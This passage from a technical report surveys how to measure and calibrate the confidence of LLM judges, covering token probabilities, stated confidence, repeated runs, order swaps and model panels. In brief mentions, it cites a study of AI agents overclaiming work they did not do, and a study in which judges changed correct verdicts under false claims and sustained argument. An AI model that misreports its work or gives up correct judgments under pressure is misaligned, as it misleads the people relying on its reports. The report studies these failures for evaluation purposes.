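For three open-weight judges, the Qwen3.5 models with 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, AUROCs ran from 0.32 to 0.49, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance. In four of the six combinations of model and benchmark, the average log-probability was higher for wrong verdicts than for right ones. Qi and colleagues call this anti-calibration, but in this report's terms it is a failure of discrimination.

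The reversal is clearest on SummEval, where the three models scored between 0.32 and 0.42. On FEVER, two of the three scored close to 0.5, the level at which confidence doesn't help tell right verdicts from wrong ones. GPT-4.1-mini also scored well below 0.5 on SummEval, so the cause may lie in that task as much as in the small models. One possible explanation is that a judge is more confident when it answers "consistent" than when it answers "inconsistent", and that most of its errors are wrong "consistent" verdicts. Trusting the low-confidence verdicts more would then work on SummEval, but a user would need a labelled test to find out that the ranking needed reversing. Qi and colleagues propose VERDI, which instead estimates confidence from the judge's written analysis.

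A related model did better when it answered directly. Li and colleagues read the label probabilities of an off-the-shelf Qwen3.8-27B that wrote no analysis, and its confidence separated right verdicts from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.73. The model version and tasks differed, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the analysis, but it shows that models of this size can have informative token probabilities.

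### Which providers return token probabilities

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can read its logits. Access to commercial models' logits is less consistent and has changed from one release to the next.

Qi and colleagues found that, as of March 2026, Anthropic returned no token probabilities for any Claude model. OpenAI's reasoning models did not return them while reasoning was on, and GPT-5.4 returned them only with its reasoning effort set to "none". Even then, support varied. In the OpenAI developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user got the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-5.4 but still had trouble with GPT-5.4-mini. In another post there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reported getting an empty list of probabilities whenever they turned on structured output, which many automated judges use.

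Google added token log probabilities (logprobs) to Gemini on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning*). Later models seem to have lost the feature. *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* reports an error message saying that the previews of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro did not support logprobs, although the same request had worked before. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, J_Kvt got no logprobs from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash but still got them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

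The forum posts are individual users' reports, and none of these sources covers GPT-6 or Gemini 4, so a developer should try the exact model and settings before designing a system around them. When a provider returns probabilities only with reasoning off, the reported probability is the judge's total probability of giving that verdict, because there are no reasoning traces to sum over. However, the judge can't work through the problem first.

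### JEV, a judge that returns only probabilities

JEV, a low-cost judge from TypeSafe, outputs only label probabilities. A request contains the material to judge, instructions and a list of allowed labels. For example, given a ledger entry that records a delivery of 11 crates and a claim that 11 crates were delivered, JEV returned 1.0 for "supported" and 0.0 for both "contradicted" and "unknown". TypeSafe doesn't publish how the model computes these numbers, so they may not strictly be token probabilities, but users read them the same way.

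Li and colleagues compared JEV with 16 other judges, mainly to find out whether its confidence could be used to decide which cases to pass to a stronger judge. The main set had 5,172 judgments: 1,850 preference pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, 3,000 HaluEval answers, 150 final answers to check against a reference, and 172 easy controls. All the language-model judges received the same instructions and returned a verdict and a probability for every label, with no explanation. The generative judges had to write their probabilities as text, so comparing JEV with GPT-6 also means comparing two kinds of confidence. For pairs, JEV's confidence is averaged over both orders of the pair.

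The table covers the preference pairs and the HaluEval answers. The two middle rows follow by subtraction from the published totals.

| JEV's confidence | Cases | Verdicts that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | 214 | 55.1% |
| 0.6 to just under 0.9 | 892 | about 71% |
| 0.9 to just under 1 | 1,412 | about 90% |
| 1 | 2,332 | 97.8% |

Accuracy rises with confidence in every band, and in the lowest band, where confidences lie between 0.5 and 0.6, it roughly matches confidence. JEV looks slightly overconfident between 0.9 and 1, where its accuracy is no higher than the lowest confidence in the band. Almost half of its verdicts (2,332) have a confidence of exactly 1, and about 50 of those count as errors. JEV and GPT-6 were both right or both wrong on all but two of the 2,332, so the errors are either mistakes that both judges make or wrong labels. The review of HaluEval labels suggests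 that many are wrong labels.

The AUROC of JEV's confidence was 0.88 on RewardBench, 0.73 on JudgeBench and 0.83 on HaluEval. Its ECE, measured on single calls, was 0.01, 0.03 and 0.07, respectively. On JudgeBench, the calibration is good but the ranking is fairly weak. JEV's confidence falls by about the right amount on hard pairs overall, but it does not separate the wrong verdicts from the correct ones very well.

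JEV's confidence was fairly stable when the request changed in ways that shouldn't matter. Reversing the order of a pair changed the verdict on 95 of the 1,850 pairs. The verdict changed on 46% of pairs with a confidence below 0.6, but on only 3 of the 1,293 pairs at 0.9 or above. The wording of the question also affected confidence. JEV can treat a two-way question as a choice between A and B or as a yes-or-no question such as "Is the correct judgment A?", and the two probabilities differed by 0.055 on average in a test on 48 examples. A user who sets a confidence threshold should therefore use only one form of the question.

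These results did not hold when JEV judged 200 general responses without reference material to check them against. It agreed with the human labels on 53.5% of the responses, with an average confidence of 0.91 and an AUROC of 0.498. The two generative judges in that test did no better.

JEV is also no longer unusual. Li and colleagues ran 21 open-weight models with the same kind of interface on the same cases. Six had accuracy within sampling error of JEV's, and six had a higher AUROC than JEV's pooled figure of 0.82.

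### Laya and the wrong temperature

Laya Typed-Decisions, a much smaller open-weight model with 421 million parameters, has the same kind of interface but is underconfident. In *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor*, Nandakishore (2026) ran it on 2,000 decisions about customer service, invoices, security incidents and the records of AI agents' work. Its accuracy was 0.767 and its average confidence was 0.553, a gap of 0.214. Accuracy was higher than confidence in every bin.

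The cause was mostly a setting called the temperature, a number T that divides every logit before the softmax:

P(v) = e^(z(v)/T) / Σ e^(z(u)/T)

A temperature above 1 pulls the probabilities together, and one below 1 pushes them apart. If the two logits on a yes-or-no question differ by 1, the confidence is 0.73 at T = 1. Laya's developers had set T to 1.98 for yes-or-no questions, which lowers the confidence to 0.62. Nandakishore used half of the test cases to fit a single temperature for all questions and got 0.469, which raises the confidence to 0.89. On the other half, this change alone reduced the ECE from 0.204 to 0.037. The AUROC changed little, from 0.766 to 0.780, as is usual with recalibration.

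A more flexible correction did worse. Before fitting anything, Nandakishore had committed to using whichever of six methods had the lowest negative log-likelihood on the fitting half. That was isotonic regression, which can fit any rising curve. On the other half, its negative log-likelihood was 0.774, compared with 0.703 for the original settings and 0.536 for the single temperature. The curve had fitted noise in the first 1,000 decisions, and it gave near-zero probabilities to some labels that turned out to be right.

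Each label in this study is an average of three samples from another language model, which has roughly 4 billion parameters, so the accuracy of 0.767 measures agreement with that model, including its mistakes. JEV does less well on the same benchmark. The benchmark's maintainers measured an ECE of 0.144 for JEV, although its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by only 0.023. The ECE is much larger than that gap, so JEV was overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others.

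Laya's confidence was informative only on the kind of decision it was trained on. When Li and colleagues gave its Typed-Decisions version preference pairs, its accuracy was about 50% and its confidence distinguished correct verdicts from errors no better than chance. CLM, another open model that returns only label probabilities, was overconfident by 0.235 to 0.401 on the six benchmarks in *CLM-as-a-Judge*. Correcting this required a temperature of about 20, whereas Laya needed one below 1. Even after the correction, CLM's confidence distinguished correct verdicts from errors better than chance on only three of the six benchmarks.

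## Asking the judge for a probability

Many commercial models return no token probabilities, and a judge that reasons first often gives its verdict token a probability close to 1. The alternative is to ask the judge to write its confidence as a number. This works with any model and adds only a few tokens to the output. It also avoids one cause of saturation. After the judge has reasoned, the tokens "A" and "70" may both have probabilities near 1, but the 70 still expresses moderate confidence in the verdict.

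### What the prompt can ask for

Most prompts ask for one of the following:

- A confidence from 0 to 100 in the verdict. On a two-way choice, this allows nonsense such as "A, 30". If A has a 30% chance of being better, the judge should have picked B.
- A rating from 1 to 5. This ranks verdicts but isn't a probability, so somebody has to check labelled verdicts to find out how often a 4 is right.
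- The probability that A is better than B. This gives the verdict and the confidence at once, so 0.3 means B with a confidence of 0.7.
- A probability for every allowed label, such as 0.7 for "supported", 0.2 for "contradicted" and 0.1 for "unknown".

Li and colleagues used the last format for their generative judges. The probabilities had to add up to 1, and the verdict had to be the most probable label so that the probabilities could not contradict it. Recent judges rarely broke these rules. Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 8 of 5,172 judgments, and GPT-6 never did, although one of its calls failed for technical reasons.

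The designer also has to choose whether the judge writes its probability before or after its reasoning. Only a probability written afterwards can reflect that reasoning, but a fluent wrong derivation may raise it. Li and colleagues' reasoning judges could think before answering, so their probabilities came after reasoning even though the output contained no explanation.

Asking for the verdict and the probability in a single call takes less compute than using two, and the probability then clearly refers to the verdict just above it. If a second call doesn't show the verdict, the model has to judge again and may disagree with its first judgment. Pasting the verdict into the second call's user message could lower the probability, because chat models are less confident in answers that aren't presented as their own.

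### The same answer in different words

Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how the wording of an answer affects a model's stated confidence in it. They showed short answers to five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and had each model write only the probability that the answer was right. One of their datasets, TriviaQA, lists several accepted forms of each answer. The models' confidence was 0.114 higher on average for the main form than for the first alternative. When the two forms were identical, the difference was −0.002.

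The main form was also closer to what the models would have written. It matched the model's own correct answer in 77% of cases, compared with 18% for the alternative. Familiar wording may therefore explain much of the difference.

Correctness had a smaller effect. On average, a correct answer got only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer to the same question. It got more confidence in 32% of the pairs, the same in 46% and less in 22%. If ties count as half, the correct answer scored higher about 55% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. The models gave less confidence to obvious errors, with answers taken from a different question averaging 0.183.

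This task is close to single-response judging, but the models were small and didn't reason, and the prompt put each answer where the model's own guess would normally go. A stronger judge may do much better. The result is still a reason to test a judge on several phrasings of the same answer, because its probability can change even when its verdict stays the same.

The wording of the question also affects the probability. Li and colleagues asked JEV's yes-or-no question once about A and once about B. The two probabilities should have added up to 1, but their sum was off by 0.045 on average and by up to 0.19. The same check works on a judge that writes its probabilities.

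### Stated and token probabilities on the same pairs

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, by Eddie Landesberg, compares the two kinds of confidence on 490 pairs of responses. Landesberg asked a judge for the probability that A was better than B, and separately read the token probabilities of "A" and "B". The table sorts the pairs by the probability each method gave A.

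| Probability of A | Stated: average | Stated: A won | Token: average | Token: A won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 0.17 | 12% | 0.03 | 31% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.29 | 41% | 0.31 | 57% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.43 | 53% | 0.50 | 38% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 0.69 | 46% | 0.69 | 36% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 0.88 | 76% | 0.98 | 61% |

The average gap between probability and outcome is 0.12 for the stated probabilities and 0.27 for the token probabilities. These averages weight every bin equally. The token probabilities cluster in the two end bins, where the gaps are 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting the bins by size would probably increase the token average. In those two bins, the judge was about 97% or 98% confident but right on only 69% and 61% of the pairs.

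The stated probabilities were informative mainly in the lowest and highest bins. In the three middle bins, A won 41%, 53% and 46% of the time, so the judge's preference was little better than a coin toss. In the 0.6 to 0.8 bin, the judge gave A an average probability of 0.69, but A won only 46% of the pairs. Landesberg doesn't give the number of pairs in each bin. If the 0.6 to 0.8 bin held more than about 20, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

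Landesberg suggests that asking for a probability makes the judge deliberate about its uncertainty. But the judge was told to give a single number with no explanation, and the experiment didn't test this idea. Landesberg also recommends stated probabilities over 1-to-5 ratings but gives no calibration results for the ratings. The paper reports no AUROC for either kind of probability, so it shows an advantage only in calibration, and recalibrating the token probabilities might reduce that advantage.

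The direction of the result is plausible, since stated confidence also had a lower ECE than token probabilities for six of the eight judges on which Tian and colleagues measured both. But which kind of confidence performs better can depend on the prompt. When Kim and Kang compared the two in models' own answers, stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.702. Token confidence scored 0.568 when they read it after the bare question and 0.757 when they read it after the prompt that had produced the answer. The answers were the same in both cases. A fair comparison for a judge should therefore use the exact prompt the judge will have in practice.

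### How current judges do

Li and colleagues' results show how much stated probabilities vary between recent models. The table gives AUROC on three benchmarks, ECE on JudgeBench, and the share of each judge's errors made with a confidence of 0.9 or more.

| Judge | AUROC, RewardBench | AUROC, JudgeBench | AUROC, HaluEval | ECE, JudgeBench | Errors at 0.9+, RewardBench | Errors at 0.9+, JudgeBench |
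|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.894 | 0.907 | 0.831 | 0.02 | 41% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.865 | 0.905 | 0.803 | 0.04 | 46% | 38% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.873 | 0.912 | 0.778 | 0.04 | 38% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.856 | 0.774 | 0.850 | 0.06 | 14% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.883 | 0.631 | 0.774 | 0.07 | 53% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.793 | 0.674 | 0.671 | 0.14 | 70% | 65% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.840 | 0.607 | 0.803 | 0.10 | 19% | 39% |
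| GPT-4.1 | 0.698 | 0.599 | 0.778 | 0.14 | 53% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.628 | 0.538 | 0.466 | 0.14 | 14% | 3% |

GPT-6's stated probabilities are good on JudgeBench by both measures. It made 24 errors on the 350 pairs, only six of them with a confidence of 0.9 or more. Gemini 3.1 Pro made 44 errors, 30 of them at that level. This weakness doesn't show on RewardBench, where Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate of the language-model judges and had an ECE of 0.01. Someone who tested only on RewardBench could easily have chosen it for its stated probabilities.

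A test that needs no labels also distinguishes the two judges. If a judge changes its verdict when the two responses swap places, at least one of its verdicts must be wrong, assuming that one response is better. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its verdict on 77 of the RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs, and on 40 of those it had reported a confidence of at least 0.9 with the responses in their original order. GPT-6 changed its verdict on 23 pairs, and its confidence in the original order was below 0.9 on all of them.

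A judge can have a low share of errors at high confidence simply because it is rarely confident. GPT-4.1 mini has the lowest share on JudgeBench, 3%, but it gave a confidence of 0.9 or more on only 28 of the 350 pairs and was wrong on four of those. Its confidence was almost useless for finding errors, with an AUROC of 0.538.

The newer OpenAI models, which reason before stating a number, do far better than GPT-4.1. The reasoning may be why, but the models also differ in many other ways. Reasoning isn't enough by itself, because Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.8-27B also ran as reasoning models and had AUROCs of only 0.631 and 0.607 on JudgeBench.

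Stated confidence also tends to cluster near the top of the scale, and a value such as 0.9 does not mean the same thing for every judge. On HaluEval, Qwen3.5-27B gave all 3,000 verdicts a confidence of at least 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted all of them. That includes the 459 counted as errors, though some of those may be labelling mistakes, which are common in HaluEval. The AUROC was still 0.786, so differences between 0.9 and 1 helped separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

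### Prose with nothing to check it against

Stated confidence was very unreliable when judges had to find factual errors in general prose from memory. Li and colleagues tested two generative judges on the same 200 general responses for which JEV's confidence had been useless. The responses were 20 to 400 words long, and human annotators had marked half of them as containing false or invented facts. Each judge saw only the user's question and the response, with no source document or search tool.

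| Judge | Agreed with the human label | Average confidence | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 54.0% | 0.94 | 0.482 |
| GPT-5.4 | 56.0% | 0.96 | 0.510 |

Guessing would give 50% agreement. A calibrated judge that couldn't tell true claims from false ones would report confidences near 0.5, but GPT-5.4's average confidence was 40 percentage points above its accuracy. Its AUROC was 0.510, close to chance, so recalibration could lower its confidences but couldn't make them useful for choosing which verdicts to trust.

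Wrong labels may account for some of this, since nobody re-checked them for this sample. But if GPT-5.4 were right 96% of the time, its agreement with the labels would fall to 56% only if about 43% of them were wrong at random, which is close to the 50% error rate of labels assigned by coin toss.

GPT-5.4 did better on 400 summaries shown with their source documents than on the general responses, which had no reference. It agreed with 69.3% of the summary labels and had an AUROC of 0.722. The missing reference may not explain the whole difference, because the summaries also differ from the general responses in content and in how they were labeled. Li and colleagues didn't run GPT-6 on either sample, and a model with more factual knowledge, or with search, might do better.

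### Where the number comes from

*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) bears on whether a stated confidence is just the token probability put into words. It examines the internals of three open models as they rate their own answers to questions. The experiments, most of them on Gemma 3 27B, tested whether the model works out its confidence when prompted for it or has already done so by the time it finishes the answer.

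Researchers placed a question and the model's answer in a prompt that ended by asking for a confidence. They then changed the model's activations, the numbers it computes for each token at each of its roughly 60 layers. The important position was the line break right after the answer. When they copied the activations there from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying in the other direction raised it. Making the same change one token later had no such effect.

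This effect peaked around layer 26. At the last token before the model states its confidence, similar effects appeared only in later layers. When the researchers stopped that token from drawing directly on the question and the answer, the output changed no more than it did in a control. With a short prompt, stopping it from drawing on the line break changed the output in about 21% of cases, roughly twice as often as the control. The model therefore seems to assess the answer as soon as it is complete, store the result and retrieve it later. The effects were partial, so other routes probably contribute.

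The stored assessment contains information beyond token probabilities. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variation in stated confidence, whereas six measures based on the answer's token probabilities together explained 10%. Even so, stated confidence distinguished Gemma's correct answers from its incorrect ones slightly less well than the average token log-probability did, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

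Kumaran and colleagues didn't test judges, but if a judge assesses its verdict in the same way, that would help explain why its stated and token confidences can differ so much. The mechanism may not apply to a prompt like Landesberg's, which asks for the probability of A without first asking for a verdict, because the model then has no finished verdict to assess.

### Training a model to state better numbers

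Developers can also train a model to state calibrated confidence. One method, RLCR, uses reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on both the answer and the confidence:

R = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and c is the stated confidence. At a confidence of 0.9, a right answer earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81. A wrong answer at 0.2 earns −0.04. The second term is the Brier score with a minus sign, so for a given answer the model earns most on average by stating the true probability that the answer is right.

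In practice, the model may rarely give the confidence values it needs to learn. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* that three open models gave a confidence below 0.5 for fewer than 5% of their answers to maths problems, and that even wrong answers mostly got high values. When they trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC didn't rise. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard maths benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

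Their explanation is that reinforcement learning adjusts a confidence value in proportion to how often the model produces it:

change in the score of value i ∝ πᵢ × (uᵢ − J)

where πᵢ is the probability of writing that value, uᵢ is its expected reward and J is the average reward over all values. If the model writes "0.3" once in a thousand answers, the update for 0.3 is a thousandth of what the reward difference alone would give, however much better 0.3 would be.

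They therefore fine-tune the model on a wider range of confidences before the reinforcement learning. Each training response gets a target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the response's outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If the model solves a question 30% of the time, a right response gets 0.65 and a wrong one gets 0.15. The training set contains equal numbers of responses for each target. Across 16 maths and reasoning benchmarks, this step lowered calibration error and improved discrimination for all five reinforcement-learning methods they tried.

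These experiments trained and tested the model's confidence in its own answers, so they don't show whether the improvement carries over to judging. A developer could use the same reward on a judge by defining z as whether the judge's verdict was right, but this would require labelled verdicts.

Improvements in a model's calibration about its own answers may carry over only partly to judging. A model can become better calibrated about its own answers by learning which questions are hard, and that should help a judge too, since judges also make more errors on hard questions. But knowing that a question is hard doesn't help a judge choose between two answers to it. In Kim and Kang's tests, stated confidence ranked the models' own right answers above their wrong ones fairly well across different questions, but it barely separated a right answer from a plausible wrong one to the same question.

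## Judging the same case several times

Another way to measure confidence is to have the judge decide the same case several times and count how often it reaches the same verdict. This works without token probabilities and doesn't depend on the judge's ability to put a number on its own uncertainty. The runs can repeat one request exactly or change something that shouldn't affect the verdict, such as the order of the responses, the wording of the instructions or the model that does the judging.

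### Repeating the same request

The simplest version, self-consistency, repeats one prompt at a temperature above zero and uses the winning verdict's share of the votes as the confidence. Ten runs give only a rough estimate. After a 7–3 vote for A, the 95% interval for the judge's long-run rate of choosing A is about 0.40 to 0.89. Even after a 10–0 vote, the interval extends down to about 0.72.

Some judges rarely change their verdict when they judge the same case again. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 runs in which an AI agent had not opened every file it was meant to cover. The judge decided whether the agent admitted this, left it out or claimed more than it had done. Over eight repeats, it gave the same verdict every time on 705 cases (91.1%). Self-consistency gives all 705 verdicts a confidence of 1.0, so it can't rank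 them, however many are wrong. Qwen 3 varied much more in *Rating Roulette* (2025), giving the same judgment all three times on only 61.3% of cases from MT-Bench.

### When all ten votes are wrong

Self-consistency measures how much the verdict varies, which is different from how likely it is to be right. Suppose a judge always prefers the longer answer. Given a correct answer of 40 words and a wrong one of 200, it votes 10 to 0 for the wrong one. In a second pair, the answers are equally long and one contains an arithmetic error. The judge finds the error in six of ten runs, so it votes 6 to 4 for the correct answer. A user who accepts only verdicts with a confidence of 0.9 or more would keep the wrong verdict and set aside the right one.

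Suppose a judge always picks the longer answer. It votes ten times on each of 100 pairs of answers, and the longer answer is better in 80 of them. All ten votes agree on every pair, so its confidence is always 1.0, but its accuracy is 0.80 and its AUROC is 0.5. A thousand votes per pair would give the same figures.

Extra votes help when the errors are random and the judge is right more often than not. If the judge has a 0.6 chance of being right in each run, the majority of 11 runs is right about 75% of the time, and the majority of 101 runs about 98%. If the chance is 0.4, those figures drop to about 25% and 2%. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) derives the same asymmetry and notes that more calls don't reduce a judge's bias.

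Some of the best evidence on repeated errors comes from models that answer questions instead of judging. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 50 samples per question on GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions with four options. On 77% of questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of its samples, and 48% of those answers were wrong. GPT-4.1-mini was slightly more accurate overall and less consistent. When it reached 80% agreement on the same questions, it was wrong 36% of the time.

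Newer models do better on easier questions, but most of their errors are still consistent. Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 financial questions in their original form and in three altered versions, such as one with the options reordered, and scored the consistency of the answers from 0 to 1. About 6% of the answers with a consistency of 0.8 or more were wrong, compared with 34% of the rest. But nearly 90% of the answers were that consistent, and they included 60% of all the errors. For most of those errors, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version.

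### Swapping the responses

Swapping the order of the two responses reveals position bias, which repeating the same order does not. Li and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 mini chose whichever response came first on 83 of the 350 JudgeBench pairs, and whichever came second on another 16. On each of those 99 pairs, repeated judgments in a single order could have been unanimous.

A tester can treat the two orders as two votes, but then the confidence is always either 1.0 or 0.5. Averaging the probabilities keeps more information:

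P(A) = ½ × [P(A) with A shown first + P(A) with A shown second]

If the judge gives A a probability of 0.95 when A comes first and 0.10 when it comes second, the average is 0.525. The verdict is still A, but with confidence barely above chance. If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.85, the confidence is 0.90.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) compared averaging token probabilities with counting votes, using four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and three benchmarks. Averaging gave a lower ECE and a higher AUROC in all 12 model-benchmark pairs. For Qwen2.5-14B on MT-Bench, the AUROC was 0.777 with averaging and 0.679 with votes. Counting two votes never gave a higher AUROC than the token probability from a single call, even though it required twice as many calls.

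The benefit of averaging depends on how confident the judge is when it changes its verdict. The table gives Li and colleagues' results for three judges on 1,850 RewardBench and JudgeBench pairs. A "flip" is a pair on which the judge changed its verdict when the two responses switched order.

| Judge | Flips with a confidence of 0.9 or more | AUROC, one order | AUROC, both orders averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
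| JEV | 3% | 0.863 | 0.858 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 0.817 | 0.905 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70% | 0.692 | 0.833 |

JEV's confidence in a single order was already low on nearly all the pairs where its verdict flipped when the responses were swapped, so averaging over the two orders added little. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5 were often confident in one order but chose the other response after the swap. Averaging lowers their confidence on those pairs.

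Averaging repeated judgments can improve ranking but worsen calibration. Li and colleagues had JEV choose among four responses to each of 100 prompts, rotated the responses through all four positions, and averaged the probabilities. The AUROC rose from 0.815 to 0.854, but the ECE also rose, from 0.046 to 0.106. Averaging probably lowered confidences that were already about right, so a tester who adds it should recalibrate afterwards.

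Swapping also does nothing about the judge that prefers longer answers. The longer answer is still longer in second place.

### Rewording the instructions

A verdict can also depend on how the tester phrases the question. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) tested 25 judges with pairs of instructions such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" Each judge saw each item twice with one wording and twice with the other. The exact repeats show how much the verdict varies when the wording stays the same, and any additional disagreement between the two wordings is the effect of rewording.

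The loss averaged 18.1 percentage points when judges rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. It was 5.7 points for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better response and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Models from the same company tend to behave alike, and once the analysis allowed for this, only the losses for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded two points. Nobody independently checked that each pair of instructions asks for the same judgment, so some of the loss may reflect real differences in meaning.

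Repeating an identical prompt can give a misleading measure of confidence. Llama3-8B gave the same coherence rating every time the prompt was repeated, which would suggest a confidence of 1.0 in every rating, but two wordings of the prompt produced the same rating only 66.8% of the time. The effect was milder for JEV. None of its verdicts changed in 96 repeated requests, but 4 of 48 changed when Li and colleagues paraphrased the rubric.

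A tester can turn this into a confidence score by writing several versions of the rubric, running each one, and counting the votes or averaging the probabilities. This has the same limit as before, because a judge that makes the same mistake under every wording still appears perfectly stable.

### Imitating several annotators

Simulated Annotators, a method from Jung and colleagues, changes the examples in the prompt. Each simulated annotator is a separate call in which the prompt shows the judge a few pairs with one person's preferences. The judge then gives its probabilities for the new pair, and the confidence is the highest average:

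confidence = max over verdicts v of (1/N) Σ P(v | examples from annotator j)

where N is the number of simulated annotators. If five of them give A probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, the verdict is A with a confidence of 0.66.

With five annotators and five examples each, the method worked well for GPT-4-turbo on AlpacaEval, a set of chat responses. Its ECE was 0.095, compared with 0.217 for token probabilities and 0.215 for stated confidence. Its AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.642 and 0.550.

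Much of that gain seems to come from varying the prompt and averaging the results, with a smaller amount from imitating people's real preferences. When Jung and colleagues replaced the annotators' preferences with random ones, the ECE still fell to 0.113 and the AUROC rose to 0.705. On a set of summaries, random preferences reduced the ECE from 0.196 to 0.079, and real ones reduced it to 0.039.

A later comparison by Badshah and colleagues was less favourable. With two Qwen2.5 judges, Simulated Annotators had a lower AUROC than averaging over both orders on all three benchmarks. For the 14-billion-parameter judge on MT-Bench, its AUROC was 0.600 with five calls, compared with 0.777 for averaging with two. But the comparison counted the annotators' votes, whereas the original method averages probabilities, and this difference may have put Simulated Annotators at a disadvantage.

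### Arguing with the judge

In *Jagged Judges* (2026), researchers at Meta tested whether verdicts survive disagreement. They ran nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 14 tasks such as deciding whether a text is toxic or AI-generated. They recorded each judge's first verdict and then tried to change it in three ways:

- **Harmless changes.** They repeated the request, added a random string to the system prompt or swapped the order of two opposing arguments. The judges changed between 2% and 9% of their verdicts.
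- **One challenge.** They sent a single scripted reply, such as a counterargument or a false claim that three reviewers disagreed. Gemini 3.1 Pro changed 7% of its verdicts and GPT-5 changed 32%.
- **Sustained pressure.** They kept up the challenges for ten turns. The false claim about reviewers changed 25% to 71% of yes-or-no verdicts, depending on the task. Another model that wrote new arguments each turn changed 62% to 91% across all tasks.

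The last range probably counts a verdict as changed if any of three persuader models succeeded, because the turn-by-turn results show about half of the verdicts unchanged after ten turns. The researchers deliberately chose difficult cases. On an unfiltered sample from one dataset, the share of verdicts that changed under scripted pressure was 5 to 13 percentage points lower.

Stability under repetition was a poor predictor of stability under pressure. Claude 4.6 Opus was the steadiest judge under harmless changes, changing only 2% of its verdicts, but it changed 44% under sustained pressure.

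On cases with known answers, 56% to 63% of the verdict changes under scripted pressure were away from the right answer, as were 70% of those under the adaptive persuader. A second round of argument is therefore a poor way to correct a judge. Right verdicts aren't necessarily easier to overturn than wrong ones, though. If a judge starts out right on 65% of yes-or-no cases and pressure overturns right and wrong verdicts equally often, 65% of the changes will be for the worse.

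The best predictor of which verdicts would change was the size of the majority among the nine judges' first verdicts. Its rank correlation with how often a case's verdict changed averaged 0.59 in absolute value, compared with 0.42 for consistency over repeats and 0.37 for consistency when the arguments swapped places. These figures measure how well each signal predicts instability, not error, and all nine judges could agree on a wrong verdict.

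### Asking several models

A panel of different models can expose errors that only one of them makes, but models tend to be wrong on the same cases. If their errors were independent, nine judges that were each right 70% of the time would almost never all be wrong together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect with nine judges from seven model families. Their main task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The right answer was the majority choice of 100 people. For each pair of judges, Kohli computed the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges are wrong on exactly the same cases. With k judges and an average correlation φ, the number of effective votes is

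effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

A panel's effective number of votes is the number of independent judges whose average would vary as much as the panel's. The average correlation between judges was 0.391, so the effective number for all nine was 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.18. Adding judges with the same correlation cannot raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Five judges already give 1.96 on average.

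The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the cases, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation where the judges had the same individual error rates but erred independently, the majority was right on about 94%. The panel's result on RewardBench was similar: it had 1.99 effective votes and was right on 92.7% of the cases, while its best member was right on 95.5%.

Agreement was still informative. The nine judges were unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 cases, and they were wrong on 9.1% of those and 36.9% of the rest. But a user who treated a unanimous vote as nearly certain to be right would have been overconfident by about nine percentage points.

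Some of the correlation comes from ambiguous cases, on which people also disagree. But ambiguity doesn't explain most of it, since the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on cases where at least 80% of people chose the same answer. Choosing models from different companies helped little, as the average correlation was about 0.44 within a family and 0.39 between families. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

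The formula also applies to repeated runs of one judge. If the runs' errors have a correlation of 0.9, ten runs are equivalent to about 1.1 independent votes.

### The cost in extra calls

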